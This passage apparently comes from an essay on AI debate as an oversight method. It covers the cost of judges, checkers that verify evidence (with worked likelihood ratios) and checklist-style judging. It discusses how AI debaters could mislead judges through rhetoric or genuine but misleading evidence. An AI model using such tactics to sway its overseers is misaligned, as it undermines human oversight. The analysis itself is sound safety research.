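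Each extra judge adds to the cost of every debate, but a single judge may be able to provide some variety. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an image task in which debate barely did better than combining one judge's verdicts on many random partial views. The author concludes that the opponent mostly made the judge harder to exploit and did little to guide it through an argument. Random views probably work less well for a long proof, where a single step can decide whether the whole proof is right.

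### Trusting the checker

All these remedies ask the judge to trust something besides the debaters, such as the company behind a signature, a journalist, a search engine or whoever chose ε. In the example where everybody without genuine evidence fakes it, adding a checker who approves all genuine items and 5% of fakes gives approved evidence a likelihood ratio of 5.6. But a judge who thinks the checker approves half of all fakes should use a ratio of only 1.6. If two judges start at a probability of 0.3 and see the same approved evidence, the one who trusts the checker ends at 0.71 and the one who doesn't ends at 0.41, so they reach opposite verdicts.

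A perfect checker would raise the ratio only to 8, because 10% of false claims have genuine evidence that seems to support them. A judge who starts at even odds and believes every claim that comes with approved evidence would be wrong one time in nine. The judge could be wrong more often if debaters looked for genuine but misleading evidence. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out that confirming a retrieved source contains a statement does not show that the statement is correct.

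Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric influenced verdicts in their study of detective stories, even though the debaters were told not to invent anything. They suggest borrowing from courts and debating competitions, where checklists and scoring rules make judges consider each part of a case. A judge in an AI debate might have to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner. Liu and colleagues report that such methods have made different judges' decisions more consistent, but they have not tested the methods on AI debates. Also, if a checklist omitted the decisive consideration, every member of a jury could make the same mistake.
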